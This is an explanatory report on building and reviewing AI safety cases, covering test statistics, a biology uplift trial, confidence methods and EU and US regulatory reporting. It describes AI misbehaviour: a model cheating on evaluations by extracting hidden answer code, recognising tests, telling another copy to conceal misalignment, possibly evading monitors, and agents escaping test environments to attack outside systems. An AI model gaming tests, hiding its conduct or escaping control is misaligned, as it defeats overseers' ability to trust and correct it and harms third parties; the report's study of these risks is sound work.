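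Process evidence is easy to collect and overrate. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) imagine two safety engineers widely known to be hopelessly incompetent. One compiles a hazard log and the other verifies it. They work independently, as a manager has documented, and their training is on record. One published technique could give this log the highest rating because it rates hazard logs on independence, attendance and whether information on competence exists.

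A second piece of evidence adds most to confidence in a claim when it could easily have contradicted the first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula that gives more weight to evidence that would be surprising, even after the first result, if the claim were false. Another set of multiple-choice virology questions will probably agree with the last set whether or not the model is dangerous, so it adds less than a laboratory trial, which might disagree.

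### How many clean tests are enough

Developers sometimes cite a run of tests without failures as evidence of safety. Such a run puts an upper bound on how often the model fails. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For rare failures, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

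Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials. In each case, if the true rate were higher than claimed, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the reviewer should be 95% sure of the claim, since that also depends on what she believed before the trials.

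A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The imaginary data-preparing agent in the scheming example behaved safely in 99.9% of 1,000 honeypots, so it failed one. Even if the honeypots were perfectly realistic, the developer could claim only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 210. If the developer then fixes the failure and reruns the same honeypots, a clean result adds very little evidence, because the developer has just adjusted the agent to pass them.

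The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and has another model reword each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 prompts. If the rewordings of a scenario all pass or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 300 trials and can claim a failure rate below 1%, not below 1 in 10,000. The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 300 and 30,000, and the developer can investigate this by checking how often rewordings of the same scenario give different results.

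Adversaries violate the assumption more severely because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts. An attacker who tries 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and will probably need fewer if he learns from near misses. He can then reuse that prompt and post it online, and the model may fail nearly every time someone uses it. A test on random prompts that finds no failures therefore supports a claim about accidents in ordinary use. For deliberate misuse, the developer needs evidence about how much effort an attack takes, such as the red-team times in the safeguards case.

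### A biology trial that found no clear difference

The same caution applies to trials with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

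The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result alone does not show that AI models cannot help novices make viruses, though a developer might want to cite it for that claim.

The trial doesn't support that claim, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

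Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After low success rates had weakened the main comparison, they also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Analyses that researchers choose after seeing the data deserve less weight, but a developer making a safety case can't ignore them, because the developer has to rule out a dangerous effect.

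To show that the effect is small, a developer would have to decide in advance how much help is too much, then run a trial large enough for the whole confidence interval to fall below that level. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the success rate, and the true rate is 6.6% with or without the models. By a standard approximation, the trial would need about 900 participants, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. A developer could use fewer participants if it chose easier tasks, but it would then have to argue that the results carry over to hard ones.

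If the pooled estimate is sound, the trial does support a more limited claim, that the models of mid-2025 probably did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task. It is also a useful check on biology benchmarks, where models had outperformed experts. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much models help novices because experts write the questions, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a bad answer.

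The paper also warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. GPT-5 became available only in the later part of the trial. To rely on these results, a developer with a newer model would have to explain why it is no more helpful than the models in the study, and why a determined attacker would not use it more effectively than these volunteers did.

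### One test and three results

The developer must also decide what counts as passing a test, and this can change the finding completely. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

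| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. The whole interval is below that limit under METR's usual rule, but the estimate is above it under either of the other rules.

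None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at software engineering. But counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to the equivalent of more than five years of full-time work. A developer should choose its rule before the test and also report the results under the other two. If the claim holds under only one rule, the choice of rule becomes a sub-claim that needs its own argument.

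METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, citing OpenAI-supplied scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those reasons may be good, but the trend supports the conclusion only if the new model does not depart suddenly from it, and a capability test should help establish whether it does. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

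### Models that recognise tests

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol look more capable. A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability or fake good behaviour. The inability and safeguards templates of 2024 and 2025 dismissed this possibility as unlikely, but it is harder to dismiss now. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also shared incident reports, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

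These observations mean that a developer has to argue that the model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested, even though they don't prove that it behaves differently. Suppose a model passes 30,000 behavioural tests but recognises 99% of them as tests. Only 300 of the results then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so they support a failure rate below 1% rather than below 1 in 10,000. The developer also may not know which 300 they are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

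METR finds the misbehaviour it saw somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring caught a model cheating and concealing things in fairly obvious ways, so METR thinks it would probably also have caught more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. That follows only if a model with those tendencies would hide them no better than it hid its cheating. METR recognises this problem for later models and says it could become more worried if they misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

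Fewer incidents could mean that the model is safer or that it hides its misbehaviour better. To tell which, a reviewer would need evidence that the model cannot easily influence, such as records of how the company trained it. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on it to conceal its intentions in that reasoning. Even so, METR says that nobody can settle the question through ordinary testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

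### Looking for reasons to doubt

METR's point about evasion is a defeater for any safety case that rests on good behaviour in tests. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. For the claim that a data analyst using the model is no match for an apprentice hacker, they might look like this:

- Rebutting: an analyst has used the model to break into a company, so the claim is false.
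- Undermining: the testing software crashed in a third of the runs, so the evidence is poor.
- Undercutting: the exercises don't predict success against real systems, so the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as an absence of doubt and argues that confidence grows as people eliminate doubts. Barrett and colleagues are less sure that eliminating a doubt should leave a reviewer more confident than she was before anyone raised it. Their hesitation seems right, because otherwise a developer could raise its reviewer's confidence by inventing weak objections and answering them.

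*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a method for judging how much confidence a case provides in its top claim. The method, Assurance 2.0, has three stages. The case's author first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the statements below it, with assumptions written out as side-claims. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top claim. Finally, the case's author lists the remaining doubts and shows that the risk from them is negligible. For example, ten minor warnings from an automated check might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

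Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of the cyber template, and recommend dividing the work as a court does. The developer argues for safety like a defence lawyer, and challengers argue against it, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside. They cite an outside review of an American missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. They also supply a checklist of common faults:

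- A word changes its meaning partway through the argument. For example, "uplift" means something stricter near the top of the case than it does further down.
- The reasoning is circular, as when the designers of a test for an ability assumed that AI systems lack it.

Some doubts cannot be handled this way. The cyber template relies on monitoring for novel attacks. If a reviewer doubts that monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from the attacks it would miss, but nobody can describe those attacks well enough to do so. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other areas of AI safety and suggest that developers might instead argue that society or the system could withstand such surprises.

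### Putting a number on confidence

The 53% figure for the six assumptions behind the hacking score is correct only if the assumptions are independent. Even without assuming independence, a reviewer can calculate a minimum confidence. Suppose a top claim needs five sub-claims to be true and she is 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one is false is at most five times 5%, or 25%, so she can be at least 75% confident that all five are true. If the sub-claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95%, but only if the sub-claims would all fail in the same circumstances.

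Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. With example probabilities of 60% to 90% for the evidence, multiplying them gave about 20% confidence, and adding up the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% for this fragment would have required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a complete safety case has many more. An author who writes out every assumption also gets a lower number than one who leaves half of them unstated.

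By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either calculation for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. Their own example has three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Subtract all the doubts from 100% | 55% |
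| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later two once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

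This is more sensible than using one formula for everything, and it explains why a second kind of evidence can raise confidence. But the result can be almost anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on a judgement about how the sub-claims relate, and a developer will be tempted to say that its pieces of evidence are independent.

The formulas can also give odd results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software for which testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, the calculation gives 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. This happens because the calculation gives the evidence no weight if the methods are not independent, although the testing would still support some confidence. A reviewer would do better to use the 95% from testing alone.

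### Counterexamples to numerical methods

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve earlier techniques for calculating confidence. For nine, they found a case where the technique gave an implausible answer. They found no reproducible worked example for two of the other three, and considered the third's example unsuitable as a starting point.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the technique gives the safety claim a score of 0.801 when the evidence for every hazard is good. If the evidence that engineers have eliminated one hazard collapses, the score falls only to 0.765, and the case still passes. If the engineers then list 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or its evidence, the score drops to 0.079. With another technique, confidence that the system is safe is about 90% when the assessor is 99.9% sure that the list of hazards is complete, and still 86%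 when the assessor is only 0.1% sure. That result should worry AI developers, because their lists of hazards are incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method avoids these counterexamples. Its protection comes from the rule that every sub-claim must pass the logical check before anyone calculates a number, so the neglected hazard should already have stopped the case. The averaging formula alone wouldn't be enough. If confidence is 80% for each of 20 hazards and 5% for one more, all weighted equally, the average is still 76%. The number is mainly useful for showing the reviewer which parts of the argument are weakest, and she shouldn't use it to decide whether to release a model.

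Graydon and Holloway list studies that could establish whether a technique is accurate, which worked examples can't do. For instance, a study could test whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, or whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

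Supplying the probabilities is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues propose a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. In their version, language models replace all the experts, so that outsiders can rerun the exercise and read the reasoning. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. Graydon and Holloway make the general point that a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. Models with similar training data might also agree because they share the same mistakes.

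Both verbal and numerical statements of confidence can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. A rough number with reasons is probably safer than a vague phrase or a precise number alone.

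### What to tell the person who decides

Confidence in an argument is separate from any probability in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that in a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions are right 95% of the time. For a dangerous system, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 40,000, and a reviewer is 95% sure that the argument is right. If it is wrong, she thinks the risk could be 1 in 100. The 5% chance of error then adds 1 in 2,000 to her estimate, which is 20 times the figure in the claim. Lowering the claimed risk to 1 in a million would hardly change her estimate, but better evidence for the weakest step might change it a lot.

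The person who decides on release may have little technical background and no time to read the whole case. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence in pictures rather than text where possible. A short written statement can still include the main doubts and what would change the conclusion. For the invented hacking study, it might read:

> We think it is 70% to 85% likely that the model does not make a data analyst as good at hacking as an apprentice. Analysts with the model solved 13 of 40 exercises on average, compared with 20 for apprentices. Our main doubt is whether the exercises predict success against real systems, and the outside reviewer puts the likelihood at 60% for that reason. We have not ruled out that the model recognised the exercises as tests. We would withdraw the claim if better prompting raised the analysts' score above 16, or if we learned of a real break-in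 by a non-expert using the model.

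## Preparing the European Safety and Security Model Report

A company that releases a frontier model in the European Union has to justify the decision to a regulator as well as to its own managers. If it has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, it does so in a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office. The company has to start work on the report long before release, because it must apply limits it set in advance and describe evaluations that may take a month.

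### From the AI Act to the report

The duty begins with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health or safety. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

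The requirement to write a Model Report comes from the Code of Practice; Article 55 doesn't mention one. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and later endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model powerful enough for that chapter to apply. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

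A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act doesn't specify what the company must show, so it has more freedom than a Signatory but is less sure what the Commission will accept. Signatories can't be completely certain either, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the EU published a harmonised European standard, it would replace the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and following it would give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

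The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A Signatory needs a Framework before it can write a Model Report. The Framework must include risk tiers, their safeguards, and a forecast of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The evaluator METR (2025) has drafted a sample Framework that companies can adapt. The Model Report applies the Framework's limits to a particular model, or to several models if it makes no sense to assess them separately.

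### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the European Commission's Chapter, every Signatory must consider four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. For each of the four, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

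The invented developer from the hacking study, whose model helped data analysts solve 13 of 40 exercises, might set these tiers:

- Tier 1: analysts using the model solve fewer than 10 exercises, so no special safeguards are necessary.
- Tier 2: they solve 10 to 19, so the developer monitors use and suspends suspicious accounts.
- Tier 3: they solve 20 or more, like apprentice hackers, so the developer offers the model only to vetted customers.

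The score of 13 puts the model in tier 2, but the developer must also add a safety margin for possible errors in its tests, later improvements in the model, and failures of its safeguards. A margin of 4 exercises would keep the model in tier 2, while a margin of 8 would move it to tier 3 and lose the developer most of its customers. The Chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so a reviewer should ask whether the developer chose the margin before it saw the score.

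Besides staying below a tier, the Signatory must explain why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If it can't, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must then strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The weakest part of this procedure is the risk estimate. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may do so in words. The Chapter's examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". One company might call a 1 in 100 chance of a deadly attack unlikely, while another might reserve the word for 1 in 10,000. If both wrote "unlikely" in their reports, the AI Office couldn't tell that the first was accepting a hundred times as much risk. A company that uses the word could at least state the range it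 has in mind.

Some Frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which could let a company accept more risk than it otherwise would because a competitor has already released an unsafe model. This is the baseline problem again, since each company can use its competitors as an excuse. The AI Office raised these clauses in July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of Signatories that it chairs. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Even this limited use is hard to reconcile with a rule that a company may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, because a competitor's unsafe release doesn't make the company's own model any safer.

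### What goes into the report

| Part | Main contents | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Model description (Measure 7.1) | Architecture, training, abilities, tendencies, uses and versions, and how the company intends the model to behave | Any use of the model to build, oversee or test other models; the system prompt |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided | Whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision |
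| Risks and safeguards (7.3) | Risk analysis, evaluation results, random samples, and safety and security measures | The limits of each safeguard; plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Why the company chose its evaluators, or why it had none |
| Changes in the risk landscape (7.5) | Discoveries that could change how the AI Office or others should assess risk | Whether people now find the model's written reasoning harder to follow |

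The reasons for proceeding are best drafted first, because the rest of the report has to support them. The short statement about the hacking study is a start, but a Model Report would also have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Signatories have some reason to keep the list of failure conditions short and vague, since they must update the report when one of the conditions occurs. The AI Office can check a condition such as "if analysts using the model solve more than 16 of the 40 exercises", whereas "if the model becomes significantly more dangerous" is open to almost any interpretation. A short list doesn't free a signatory from updating, because the Chapter gives other grounds, such as a serious incident. But a precise list would make it harder for the signatory to claim later that nothing important had changed.

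In the risk analysis, a Signatory has to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. This helps readers tell whether the Signatory is relying on the model's inability to cause harm or on the safeguards.

Signatories must provide all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how they scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. A developer reporting METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would have to explain how the testers counted cheating. The developer could still leave out some awkward results, because it is the first to judge which evaluations are relevant.

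The five random samples from each evaluation are a modest check. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of its runs. Five random transcripts have about a 10% chance of including a cheating run, and the AI Office would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the Signatory must provide, without being asked, any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Five samples are more useful for spotting common faults, such as software that crashes halfway through a test.

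The report must also describe the company's security. Each Signatory states which attackers it means to keep out. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months for the operation. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's computers. The Chapter lists specific protections, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every copy, and a Signatory that uses something else must show that it achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

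### How rigorous the evaluations must be

Appendix 3 of the Chapter sets the standards for evaluations. They apply to the full assessment before release but not to lighter tests during development. Signatories must show that the results are accurate for the test itself, that they predict what happens outside it, and that other people could reproduce them.

Several of the problems described in earlier sections fall under these standards. The Chapter mentions sample size and statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) as part of a test's accuracy. A company that cited the novice biology trial as proof of safety would have trouble meeting this standard, because the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. The company might document how the test environment differs from actual use to address how well the test predicts real behaviour.

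Testers must try to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, which is demanding if those attackers include a well-funded group. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests, though nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out deception in every case. A company that relies on safeguards must test how well they withstand deliberate attacks, and the more its decision depends on them, the more thorough the tests must be.

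The testers need relevant expertise, which could mean a doctorate, a recognised evaluation method they developed, or three years of work in the field. They also need enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a company that gives its testers the finished model one week before launch will struggle to meet the standard.

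Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model similar to an earlier safe model. The second is for a company that has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. That company may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

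An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the Signatory financially and reaches its conclusions free from the Signatory's control. It is unclear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would qualify. The Signatory must not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which stops the Signatory from learning the questions and training its next model on them.

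### Models similar to an earlier one

A company that releases a small, cheap version of an existing model may not have to repeat all this work, because Appendix 2 lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model must satisfy three conditions:

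1. It was on the market before the Chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Chapter assumes this for the company's own models. A competitor's model qualifies only if the company has everything it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights.
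3. There is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then do no better than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, though the company may ignore minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, or know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably make the new one more dangerous. If it is uncertain about these comparisons, it must include a wide enough safety margin.

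A model that qualifies for a risk doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it also doesn't need an updated report every six months. These exemptions seem reasonable for a smaller version of a well-tested model, but they offer little to a company whose new flagship is more capable than any model before it.

The first condition is doubtful because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has ever shown that its risks are acceptable. The third condition helps only if someone already has grounds for concern. This may not matter much for harms that early models could hardly have caused. But the chairs named OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models of the time, and a company might have trouble justifying the risks of such models from scratch.

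Small improvements could also add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Chapter doesn't expressly forbid this, but its wording suggests that a model that was only partly assessed hasn't gone through the full process and so can't be a reference. The AI Office could settle the question by confirming this reading.

If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time if its new model is unsafe in the same way.

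### Deadlines and publication

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company needs a Framework | Approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a qualifying model, and at least two weeks before release |
| A new model goes on the market | The AI Office has the Model Report by then |
| The company needs more time | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report sent without delay |
| The company deliberately changes a model on the market | Assessment and updated report complete before the change goes on the market |
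| The company approves an updated report | The AI Office has it within five business days |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months |
| A serious incident involves the model | A first report within 2 days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

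The interim report that a company sends during the 15-day extension doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence that it is safe.

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. It still has to update an unchanged model's report if something else undermines the report's reasoning, such as a better test that reveals a hidden ability.

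The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similar to a safe reference model. Outside researchers therefore can't assume that every Model Report has a public version, or that a summary includes the results needed to check its conclusion.

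In November 2025, the Commission published a template for one of these documents, the serious incident report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

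*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can use these powers. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own staff have. It can make the company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their links with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company that receives preliminary findings against it has at least 21 days to reply.

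In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the company has broken the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which would give it a source of information besides the companies' own reports.

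The AI Office may not have enough people to use that information well. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission announced a team of 38 shortly before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

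The first serious test of the new powers came when models escaped during evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In September, a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

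The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and in early November sent them specific questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the AI Office still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A company that doesn't know this could send an honest report and still leave out an important incident.

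By October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step.

### Models that are still in testing

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue it doesn't apply to models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

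Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, though this could mean only the development of models that later go on the market. Signatories to the Code went further by agreeing to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so breaking this promise might not be enough to justify a fine.

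The dispute matters for Model Reports because a company must provide one only when it puts a model on the market. A more dangerous model could go without one for as long as only the company's own staff use it. An escape during testing can still affect an existing report, because incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" are grounds for an update. If an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and the company already sells one with much the same abilities, the company may have to explain to the AI Office why its justification for the released model still holds.

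## Reports required by American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws share most of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core template. Large developers must publish a framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents. Unlike the European Code, the three laws do not expressly require a company to justify accepting the remaining risk. They mostly require it to describe what it does, follow its own framework and not mislead anyone, although each contains wording that could support a more demanding reading.

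### Who and what the laws cover

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

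They also use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
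- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives no probability, so each company has to decide how likely a disaster must be to count as "material". It also omits some harms that the European Code covers, including large-scale manipulation. If a data analyst uses a model to attack infrastructure and directs the attack herself, the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does, because the model has human oversight.

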